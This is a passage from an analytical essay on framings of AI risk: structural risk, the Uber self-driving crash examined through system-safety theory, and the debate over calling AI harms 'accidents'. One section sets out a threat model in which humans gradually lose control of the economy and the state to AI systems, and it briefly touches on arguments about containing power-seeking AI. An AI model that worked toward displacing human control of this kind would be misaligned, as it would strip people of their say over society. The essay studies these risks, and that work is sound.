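They illustrate the second direction with Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018, which they trace partly to commercial and career pressures on the company's engineers. They also quote Bob Work, an American defence policymaker, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". Work was well aware of the danger of accidents, so better information about the technology would not have changed his reasoning, though a change in what he expected adversaries to do might have.

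Legislatures, agencies and courts can alter such pressures within a country, but no comparable authority exists between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as cases where rivals still cooperated, at least for a while. Many social scientists and historians spend their careers studying bad outcomes that nobody necessarily wanted, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted them to join the engineers and ethicists already working on AI policy.

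### Kilian's framework

The 2019 essay mostly posed questions. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) tried to build a framework for analysts to answer them. The May 2025 revision sorts structural risks by what first caused them.

In some cases, social pressures or norms come before the dangerous AI system. A company might release a misaligned model without testing it thoroughly because a competitor is close behind. Kilian's longer example is programmers' custom of publishing their work for anyone to use. If a state builds an openly released model into its defence networks, unaware of a critical flaw, that state and the others connected to those networks depend on the developer's safety standards.

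In other cases, the AI system comes first and changes the society around it. Kilian's main example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which he thinks helped to polarise politics. He often supports this by saying that people widely believe it, which is weaker than showing it. He also describes a drug-discovery AI system that people deliberately repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons in under six hours. A tool like that lowers the skill an attacker needs, whether or not anyone has used one in an attack.

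Kilian treats feedback loops separately because he considers them especially dangerous. Companies cut corners on safety to stay ahead, while governments that see AI as a matter of national security invest more in it, which raises the stakes for the companies. Precautions by the United States and China have also given each side new grounds to suspect the other. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, partly out of distrust. According to Kilian, the restrictions led to a black market and accelerated China's efforts to make its own chips.

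He attributes these patterns to three underlying forces, trust, power and incentives, which act on individuals, organisations, states and the whole world. Mapping a risk this way is meant to show where to intervene. For example, a company might skip safety tests under market pressure, and an army might deploy an untested system because it distrusts a rival. Both have been hasty, but a product regulator could restrain only the company.

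Kilian also proposes an index of structural risk that would score how fast AI is spreading, how deeply businesses and armed forces have integrated it, how well policy is keeping up, and how dependent people and organisations have become. Analysts could feed the scores into simulations in which companies and states follow simple rules, and run them hundreds or thousands of times to look for unexpected patterns. He says the index would measure forces that contribute to risk, not the probability of any particular disaster. Its value would depend on whether high scores precede trouble, which will be hard to establish, particularly because some of the inputs rest on expert judgement about things like press reports. The three forces are also broad enough to fit almost any event, so finding them in a case does not by itself explain much.

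### Catastrophe without a malfunction

Most of Kilian's examples end in an accident, an attack or a war. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to existential catastrophe that requires none of these.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve human interests even moderately well. People deliberately steer these systems to some extent, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work. Someone can reliably buy a cup of coffee because she has money, and she has money mainly because somebody wants her labour. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour likewise has a reason to give them a say. The researchers think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

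Suppose AI systems come to do most jobs better and more cheaply than people. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that do not. Labour's share of American GDP, which has been around 60% for over a century, falls towards zero. Workers lose their wages, much of their influence as consumers, and the leverage they had from being able to strike. A state that taxes AI profits no longer needs its citizens' work. None of this requires an AI system to malfunction or seek power, because people hand over control for ordinary commercial reasons.

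People might remain comfortable for some time. In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, humans live well on investments or government payments but lose their say over what the economy does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford necessities.

Karnofsky gave gradual harms less weight partly because there would be time to respond to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that resisting them can still be hard, because pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on influencing policy and public opinion. If they succeed, they profit more, and the next round of resistance is harder.

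The scenario also weakens Carlsmith's reassurance that people would contain a system that does not seek power. His reasoning applies best when a system does something its owners want to stop, and less well when they are pleased with the results. For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

Whether gradual loss of control counts as an accident depends on whether the outcome or the behavior of each system has to be unintended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional, while stressing that it involves many agents and no single defining event. The outcome is unintended, since nobody sets out to disempower humanity. But the harm falls outside accident risk, because each system can do exactly what its designers wanted. There is also no malicious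 user.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the gradual scenario too smooth, because feedback in it always makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks history gives good reason to expect collective action and open conflict, which could halt the process or redirect it. He also allows that events might follow the scenario for a long time before unrest broke out.

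Jedlička's objection is stronger against the predicted outcome than against the mechanism said to cause it. Firms could lose business by keeping humans in charge even if a political movement later forced all of them to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses resistance and argues that it would be difficult, so the two sides disagree about how strong it would be. Past struggles over technology are an imperfect guide, because the workers involved could still withhold labour that somebody needed.

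### A third category or a way of looking at any case

The 2019 essay presents structure as a perspective, although its title ends with "Accidents, Misuse and Structure", which reads like a list of three kinds of risk. Later writers have used both readings. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks side by side. Kilian introduces structural risk as a distinct category, but later in the same paper says it is clearer to think of it as a perspective.

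Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in a forum post titled *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, tried to clear up confusion about the concept, including their own. They concluded that structure is primarily a perspective that anyone can apply to any risk, so on their view it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and whether changing them would reduce it more than another measure would.

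Their examples show why a threefold list fails. The table below simplifies some of them. Incentives matter in every row, but half the rows also involve an accident or a misuse.

| Example | Direction of influence | Accident or misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers disable a safety feature so that their product compares well with rivals | Structure on AI | Accident, at least in part |
| Researchers publish language models to build their reputations, and others use them to spread misinformation | Structure on AI | Misuse |
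| Competent firms hand control to AI systems little by little to stay competitive | Structure on AI | Neither |
| Cheap AI text encourages propaganda, and people stop trusting information they need in a crisis | AI on structure | Misuse |
| AI makes hidden nuclear weapons easier to find, and deterrence weakens | AI on structure | Neither |
| AI makes surveillance more rewarding, and privacy erodes | AI on structure | Neither |

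The share of incidents counted as structural depends on whether an analyst treats structure as a third category, alongside accidents and misuse, or as a perspective that applies to all incidents. In a hypothetical set of a hundred incidents, sixty are accidents, thirty are misuse and ten are neither, and competitive pressure contributed to seventy of them. An analyst using the first approach would report that 10% of the incidents were structural, while one using the second would report that structural causes played a part in 70%. Both figures are correct, but a minister who heard only the first would probably spend much less on changing incentives.

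"Structural" is better read as a perspective on risk than as a category of risks, because accidents and misuse can also have structural causes. Still, cases like gradual disempowerment need a name, and "structural" is the obvious candidate. Clarke and Whittlestone accept that a writer could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, if the writer makes this clear and tolerates vague boundaries.

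They wrote in their post that the Uber crash could be described well as an accident risk because the engineers had shown some incompetence. A commenter objected that it was hard to imagine the engineers hadn't realised they were making the cars less safe. The commenter thought they had decided to put appearances ahead of safety, perhaps telling themselves that it would make little difference or that their jobs left them no choice.

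Clarke largely agreed and had by then lost much of the earlier enthusiasm for structural risk. The concept now seemed mostly to add "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Clarke thought the important thing was to remember that failures can come from malintent, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. One could label each case by whichever was mostly responsible, but Clarke thought it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

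This is a sensible simplification, and it allows several causes to operate at once. But it doesn't fit an engineer who understands the danger, wishes nobody harm and goes ahead to protect his career. He is neither malicious nor incompetent, which leaves only incentives, and those describe the pressure on him but not his decision. Another comment on the post fills this gap by listing lawyers' grades of fault, much like those in the *Model Penal Code*. An investigator needs both the list of causes and the grades of fault, since two engineers under identical pressure may differ in what they knew and in whether they gave in.

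### Whether anyone is to blame for a structural harm

The word "structural", which critics of the word "accident" often prefer, may excuse people just as easily. Rohin Shah, first author of the Google DeepMind paper that separates mistakes from misalignment, made this point in a comment on Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He wrote that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural" suggested to him that "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong".

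Krueger saw the rhetorical force of this but thought "structural risk" was often the more accurate description. He feared that if people avoided the term, they would conclude that developers only needed to be more careful, and would miss the incentives that discourage care.

A recent example bears out Shah's worry. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI organisations may drift towards failure "not through negligence or malice" but through organisational dynamics like those that preceded earlier technological disasters. They could complete every safety process and still drift, because the same dynamics operate through those processes. This may well describe how things go wrong, but it does not show that nobody was negligent or reckless. When an organisation grows used to warning signs, some members may have missed a risk they should have noticed, and others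 may have noticed it and carried on. Whether anyone did either depends on the details of what people saw and were told.

The structural argument does not require excusing anyone. In the race between the five developers, one firm's care barely changes the total risk, but whichever firm launches hastily still imposes a 10% risk when it could have imposed 2%. Saying that a rival would have done the same is a weak defence, as it would be for a getaway driver to tell a court that the gang could easily have hired someone else.

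A developer might have a better defence if it launched early to stop a more careless rival from launching first. Its purpose would then count in its favour, as it does for an ambulance driver who speeds. If its system carried an 8% risk and its rivals' systems carried 10%, it could at least argue that it had made the world slightly safer, but it couldn't argue this if its own system also carried a 10% risk.

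The avalanche comparison can mislead because snow piles up without anyone deciding that it should, whereas people do decide to announce a launch date, to tie a manager's bonus to it, or to oppose a law that would bind every competitor equally. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door but people choose whether to walk through it. Tracing the causes of a harm further back will often reveal more people who made such choices, including some who never touched the AI system.

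In other cases there may be hardly anyone to blame. A shopkeeper who replaces her bookkeeper with software contributes very slightly to the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, and she has no particular reason to think she is endangering anyone. Accusing millions of people like her would be unfair and would not change the competition they face.

When someone is at fault, holding them liable can change the incentives. Suppose launching first in the five-way race is worth £100 million. If all five developers rush, each has a 20% chance of winning and so expects £20 million. One that switches to careful testing expects only £5 million. Now suppose the courts make any developer that causes a disaster pay £800 million.

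- Hasty: £20 million − (20% × 10% × £800 million) = £4 million
- Careful: £5 million − (5% × 2% × £800 million) = £4.2 million

With this penalty, being careful is slightly more profitable than rushing, even if every rival rushes. But the penalty has to be about eight times the prize, and many companies would go bankrupt before paying that much. A large enough catastrophe might also destroy the courts that would collect it. A regulator could avoid both problems by fining companies that skip their tests, before anything has gone wrong. However, it could fine only companies in its jurisdiction, and the race may include developers in a country whose government wants them to win.

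## The system-safety critique, tested on real crashes

Engineers who build aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors argued about what causes accidents long before anyone applied the word to machine learning. Many of them work in system safety, which treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations. They are comfortable with the word "accident" but object to explanations that stop at the part nearest the harm, such as a stuck valve, an inattentive driver or, in AI, a badly chosen objective function. The Uber crash of 2018, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced partly to commercial pressure, is a good test of this objection because federal investigators examined both the car's software and the company that operated it.

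### Leveson's definition and her control model

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined an accident in her textbook *Safeware* (1995) as an undesired and unplanned, but not necessarily unexpected, event that results in at least a specified level of loss. Her definition therefore covers harm that a designer foresaw, whereas "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" requires "unexpected results". To apply her definition, people must also decide in advance what counts as a loss, such as a death, a polluted river or a month of warehouse orders.

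Safety engineers traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. Leveson's 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* called for a less subjective method. Two investigators can trace the same chain back to different points, and each call their stopping point the root cause. Chains also explain little when every part did what its designers intended. "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," Leveson told the trade magazine Control. The retailer's lost orders could be an example. The locks protected the tables, the permissions let the agent do its job, and the agent finished on time, so an investigator looking for a broken part would find only an old backup.

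Her alternative is STAMP, which stands for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. It treats safety as a problem of control. Every system has constraints that must hold if nobody is to get hurt, for example that a train must not move while its doors are open. Controllers enforce those constraints, and a controller can be a piece of software, a driver, a manager or a regulator. Each controller sends instructions to the level below, gets information back, and relies on a model of what is going on there. A train driver who believes the doors are shut is using such a model. An investigator asks much the same questions at every level:

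- Which constraint was this controller supposed to enforce?
- Did it give a dangerous instruction, omit a necessary one, or act at the wrong time?
- What was wrong with its model of the process, and what information would have corrected it?

This approach can also explain how a system becomes dangerous without anyone deciding that it should. People make a series of small changes, each sensible enough on its own, until an ordinary slip can cause a disaster.

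In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson calls blame the enemy of safety because it diverts attention from how the system as a whole produced the loss. She wants investigators to look beyond the nearest culprit to prevent further losses, not to find more people to punish.

### Perrow and the normal accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because they combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. Coupling is tight when one step follows quickly from another, with little slack and few chances to intervene. Perrow classed universities as complex but loosely coupled, since a mix-up over a lecture need not be fixed at once,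 and dams as tightly coupled but fairly simple. In a system with both features, small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them.

His main case was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to its steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left valves closed, blocking the water. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and opened a relief valve, which then stuck open. A light in the control room made it appear that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument made it appear that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

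Perrow thought it unfair to blame the operators at Three Mile Island for misunderstanding a combination of faults that made sense only afterwards. He also warned that extra safeguards can add complexity and so create new ways for a system to fail; the relief valve that stuck at Three Mile Island was a safety device.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, answered by studying "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which ran hazardous systems with remarkably few accidents. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing, and in an emergency whoever knew most made the decisions, regardless of rank. People also had good reason to admit mistakes. In one often-repeated story, a sailor who reported losing a tool on deck received a commendation, even though the ship had to divert its aircraft while the crew searched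 for it.

These findings show that organisations differ greatly in how safely they run similar technology. They do not quite refute Perrow, who claimed that accidents were inevitable in the long run but did not say how often. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. The absence of any accidental nuclear explosion seemed to favour the Berkeley researchers, but Sagan found a long series of near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained more of the record.

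Leveson doubts that accidents in complex systems are inevitable. Engineers cannot predict every sequence of events in such a system, but they can analyse its hazards and rule out whole classes of accident. For example, they can replace a dangerous chemical with a harmless one, or shape two connectors differently so that nobody can plug in the wrong one. Neither measure adds a safeguard that could itself fail.

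AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018). He argued that even AI systems with narrow tasks are often opaque, tightly coupled to other systems, and used in competitive settings, so their errors can cascade quickly and be hard to notice or contain. He considered some large failures inevitable, but thought regulators could still learn from the features that make a technology prone to them. In a later article on military AI, he doubted that assurances of meaningful human control would be enough to prevent such accidents. The Uber crash is relevant here because Uber relied on a human to catch the software's mistakes.

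### Three of the 2016 problems, revisited

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested three of the five problems from the 2016 paper by finding real cases that seemed to fit each one and looking for what the definitions left out. They present this as an initial investigation. A few cases picked to match the categories cannot show how common any cause is, but they can show whether the categories capture what mattered in those cases.

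Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal car crashes as examples of safe exploration, the problem of limiting harm while a system learns. Uber and Tesla both used data from public roads to improve their software, which exposed other road users to cars that were still in development. Reporters focused on the engineering failures. Raji and Dobbe reply that everyone should have expected failures because the products were "effectively in public beta-testing", and that the important question was how the companies had prepared for them.

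### What the car detected in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

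Uber's software detected objects by radar, laser and camera and classified them as vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians or "other". It then predicted each object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. The typical goal for a car in a traffic lane, for instance, was to continue along that lane. Two design choices proved disastrous: the software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's class, and it never gave a pedestrian away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still have predicted from Herzberg's movement that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

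| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
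| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system had tracked her for more than four seconds before it registered an emergency. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later it no longer could.

The car still did not brake hard. Uber's engineers had capped automatic braking at about 0.7 g, or seven-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity. If avoiding a crash required harder braking than that, the software held off braking for one second so that it could check for a false alarm and the operator could take over. It did not alert her when this delay began. If braking within the cap still could not prevent the crash after the delay, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before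 the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority. Perrow would have recognised the problem, since a second safeguard had created a new way for the first to fail. But Uber's engineers were able to fix it after the crash by changing their radar's frequency and working with Volvo to set priorities between the two systems.

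Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system left on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result and assumed perfect sensors. However, a British testing organisation, Thatcham Research, drove a standard model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply.

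### The operator and the company

Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was supposed to watch the road with her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake. The NTSB found that she had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards where she kept her phone. On an earlier lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to prevent the crash.

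She had told investigators she was using the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

The NTSB was almost as critical of Uber. The division testing the cars had more than a thousand employees but no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety, though he lacked experience managing it. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

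Uber also had reason to doubt that its operators were watching the road. Each car had a camera pointed at the driver's seat. Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Uber had also used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators for people crossing where they shouldn't, a hazard its software was not designed to handle.

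In Leveson's terms, most of the controllers had a faulty model of what they were controlling. The software erased part of its model of Herzberg every time it reclassified her. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times under computer control, so she had little reason to expect trouble on that lap. Uber's managers had a source of feedback about their operators but seldom used it. Arizona required no application from companies that tested with an operator on board, so state officials had not examined Uber's safety arrangements.

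Raji and Dobbe slightly misstate the NTSB's finding when they write that it declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause. The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

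This ranking illustrates Leveson's complaint about root causes. Either an attentive operator or Volvo's brakes could probably have prevented the crash, and the evidence does not show why one omission should count as the cause and the other as a contribution. The NTSB asked Uber to finish building a safety management system, and asked federal and state officials to review companies' safety plans, which suggests that it did not treat Vasquez's failure as the main thing to fix.

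In a statement attached to the official "Highway Accident Report", Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the crash "was not an accident", because accidents are unforeseeable and people could have predicted everything about this one except its exact time and place. It was an accident by Leveson's definition, which allows for accidents that are expected, though she and Landsberg would probably agree on nearly everything that went wrong.

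### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber before, so they sent the case to neighbouring Yavapai County for a charging decision. Its county attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), replied that March that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and gave no reasons. She said her office had reviewed the evidence thoroughly, but her letter came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

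In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, as Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Endangerment is the lesser offence but requires a more culpable state of mind. The original charge alleged negligence, whereas Arizona's law, reproduced in Justia's *§ 13-1201* (2023), defines endangerment as "recklessly" exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. However, a plea bargain is weak evidence of what a defendant was thinking, since both sides also want to avoid the uncertainty of a trial.

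The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position Vasquez was in a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the human in an automated system can do the reverse, protecting the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure she had limited power to prevent. Her examples included Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which people struggling with confusing automation drew much of the blame.

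Vasquez was the only person convicted over Herzberg's death. Gizmodo's *Human Pleads Guilty in First Ever Self-Driving Pedestrian Death* treated her plea as settling a long debate about who was to blame, with the answer "it's the human". NHPR reports that her lawyer told the court Uber should share the blame, because with one person in the car such a crash was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

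That job was harder than it sounds, because people are very poor at monitoring automation for rare failures. The NTSB cites research showing that they get worse as the failures become rarer. If, for illustration, a car needs its operator to step in once in every 1,000 laps, an operator who has completed 73 laps has a 93% chance of never having had to do so. From her own experience, she would conclude that the car can manage. But a company running 40 cars for ten laps each a night will need an operator to step in every two or three nights. If its operators look away a tenth of the time, nobody will be watching when one is needed about once every 25 nights. The company can foresee this far more easily than any of its operators can.

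Vasquez still bears some of the blame. Uber had trained her for three weeks and forbidden phones, and no design flaw made her stream a television show. Elish's idea is useful here because it concerns how people distributed the blame and does not require the operator to be innocent. Vasquez was convicted of a crime, while Uber, which had given her sole charge of the car and rarely checked whether she was watching the road, received only recommendations.

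### Tesla, Watson and the side effects people choose

The other crash in Raji and Dobbe's paper happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla Model S drove into a truck crossing its path while using Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. The system did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. It neither braked nor warned the driver, who died without having taken over. Raji and Dobbe connect this with research on "safe interruptibility", which aims to ensure that people can stop an AI system. The driver could have stopped the car at any time, but he relied on Autopilot too much to be ready to do so. Autopilot checked his attention mainly by monitoring how he handled the steering wheel, which was not an effective test.

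In this case the NTSB also blamed the truck driver for failing to give way. In 2017, the year before the Tempe crash, it asked six manufacturers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were paying attention. Inattention among people supervising automated cars was therefore already a documented danger when Uber removed its second operator.

Raji and Dobbe chose IBM's Watson as their example of the scalable oversight problem. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version meant to recommend cancer treatments. Privacy laws kept patient records from its developers, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles instead. This fits the 2016 description well, since the developers had to use a substitute that was easier to get than what they cared about. Watson's advice was often too general to help doctors. Raji and Dobbe suggest that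 some tasks don't suit machine learning, and note that Watson did better with genetic data, which is structured and consistently recorded.

Raji and Dobbe also describe a cancer drug that regulators approved in 2018 on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. Raji and Dobbe imply that this limitation helped to end the Houston project, but a 2017 article they cite had reported the break with IBM before the drug was approved. The project is a weak example of an accident, because no physician there trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. It wasted money but injured no one, and it illustrates fairly well how cautious users can prevent an accident.

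Raji and Dobbe depart furthest from the 2016 paper in their discussion of side effects. In that paper, a robot breaks a vase because its designers forgot to mention the vase. Raji and Dobbe object that developers sometimes know about a harm and accept it because somebody else bears it. Netflix released viewing records for a competition to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over their exposed private information. Developers of facial recognition collect millions of faces, and poorly paid workers label disturbing images. A better impact penalty would not prevent any of these harms, because they come from how people make the system, not from what it does once it is running.

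These harms are real, but calling them side effects stretches the term from an agent's actions to a company's business decisions. Even so, a foreseen harm to people outside the company is not a design error, and a vocabulary based on what designers did not intend does little to help judge whether they should have accepted the harm.

### How much of the cause is technical

The Tempe crash provides the best evidence on this, because the NTSB considered so many things that might have gone differently.

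| Change | Evidence that it would have helped |
|---|---|
| Uber's later software, which keeps an object's past positions and allows for jaywalkers | In Uber's own simulation, it brakes more than four seconds before the original impact and avoids the crash |
| Volvo's emergency braking left on | Simulations and a closed-course test |
| An attentive operator | The NTSB's analysis of sight lines and braking distances |
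| A second operator | Untested, though the NTSB considered it a lost safeguard |
| Regular review of the recordings | Untested, though it could have revealed her use of the phone |
| State approval of Uber's safety plan | Untested, and the NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether such rules work |

Better software would probably have saved Herzberg even if the operator had still been looking at a phone, which supports a technical explanation of the crash. Raji and Dobbe therefore overstate their case when they say investigators hardly ever attribute such cases to a technological malfunction. The NTSB did not use that phrase, but it made several findings about what the software could not do. The evidence for technical changes is also stronger than the evidence for organizational ones, partly because engineers can rerun a car's software against a recorded crash but cannot test how Uber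 would have done with a safety department.

The 2016 categories fit the crash less well than the general technical approach does. Uber's car was following flawed rules while the company collected data, not trying risky actions to learn from them, as the robot with the wet mop was. But the advice on safe exploration applies quite well to the company. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it kept its cars to a one-mile loop and 25 miles per hour, with two people in each car. These limits are much like letting a quadcopter experiment only when it is high enough to recover.

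The cases do not refute the technical framing, which was never meant to cover everything. It explains why the car did not brake, but not why Uber had put a car with those limitations on a public road at night, with one person to supervise it and hardly anyone checking on her. Its weakest point is the definition that requires a harmful result to be unexpected. Uber's operators routinely met jaywalkers, and the company employed operators because it expected the software to make mistakes.

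The distinction matters for prevention because a technical repair affects only the systems that receive it. Uber rewrote its software, restored the second operator and hired experienced safety managers. Arizona suspended Uber's testing but did not change its rules for cars with an operator on board, and twenty months after Herzberg's death another developer could still test there as Uber had.

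## The responsibility critique and the defence of the word "accident"

Landsberg refused to call Elaine Herzberg's death an accident because people could have predicted it. In January 2023 David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, raised much the same objection to the way his colleagues talked about existential risk from AI, the risk that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, he complained that "accident" lets the people who build AI off too lightly. Many who replied defended the word.

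### Krueger's argument

The post mixes claims about AI developers with claims about English. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly as follows:

1. When a technology could do serious harm to outsiders and no regulation prevents it, people will by default deploy it recklessly or negligently. AI is such a technology.
2. If AI then causes a catastrophe, the people who researched, built or deployed it should have known better, and some of them almost certainly did. Good intentions do not excuse them, and neither does failing to predict exactly how the system would go wrong.
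3. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, so the word absolves those people.
4. "Misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the harm and got it. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit.
5. Most of the danger therefore fits neither word, and researchers should stop dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse unless they add caveats.

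Krueger thought the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change. He was dismayed that more people in AI safety did not see it this way. Even the disaster stories told by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, involve developers racing each other and teams talking themselves into cutting corners.

After the first replies, he added two clarifications. He accepted that "accident" can mean a result that nobody deliberately chose, but he did not think people usually use it that way. He also explained that he objected mainly to classifying every risk as either "accident" or "misuse". This makes his position easier to defend, since someone could find "accident" harmless on its own and still agree that the two categories leave out too much. He thought the distinction had probably been a useful simplification in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for pointing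 out that misuse was not the only danger.

### Would developers really take the risk?

Few of the replies directly disputed the claim about reckless deployment, which concerns behaviour rather than wording. Erich Grunewald came closest when he pointed out that planes crash regularly and everyone calls the crashes accidents, although aircraft manufacturers usually take the risks very seriously. His main point was about the word "accident", which he understood in roughly Leveson's sense of an unplanned and undesired loss, but his example also shows that a dangerous industry need not be reckless. However, aviation is heavily regulated, and Krueger was describing what happens without regulation.

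A more obvious difficulty is that a developer who wiped out humanity would die too, so the harm would not fall only on outsiders. But this may not deter him much. Suppose a launch would make its developer very rich but carries a 1% risk of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss is 80 million lives, but the developer's own risk of death is 1%. Some mountaineers take similar risks for much smaller rewards. A developer who weighed only his own prospects might therefore go ahead, imposing nearly all of the danger on people who had no say.

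A commenter who posts as Dagon doubted that anyone could apply "negligent" cleanly. Dagon argued that the line between accident and negligence is always a bit political, because drawing it means assigning blame based on what would have happened in other circumstances. For cases where no single developer behaves badly enough to count as negligent, Dagon preferred Yudkowsky's term "inadequate equilibrium", meaning a bad situation that nobody can improve by acting alone. Krueger found the term too specific and too much like insiders' jargon. Developers can still be at fault in such an equilibrium, as the hasty ones were in the invented race between five developers.

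### Whether "accident" implies that nobody is to blame

Most of the argument was about the word "accident". John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, told Krueger that he usually associated it with a painfully obvious risk that nobody had mitigated, which he thought was how engineers used it about industrial accidents. Seb Farquhar answered that the two men did not really disagree. If accidents are obvious harms that happen without negligence, then unintended harm caused by negligent developers belongs in a separate category between accident and misuse.

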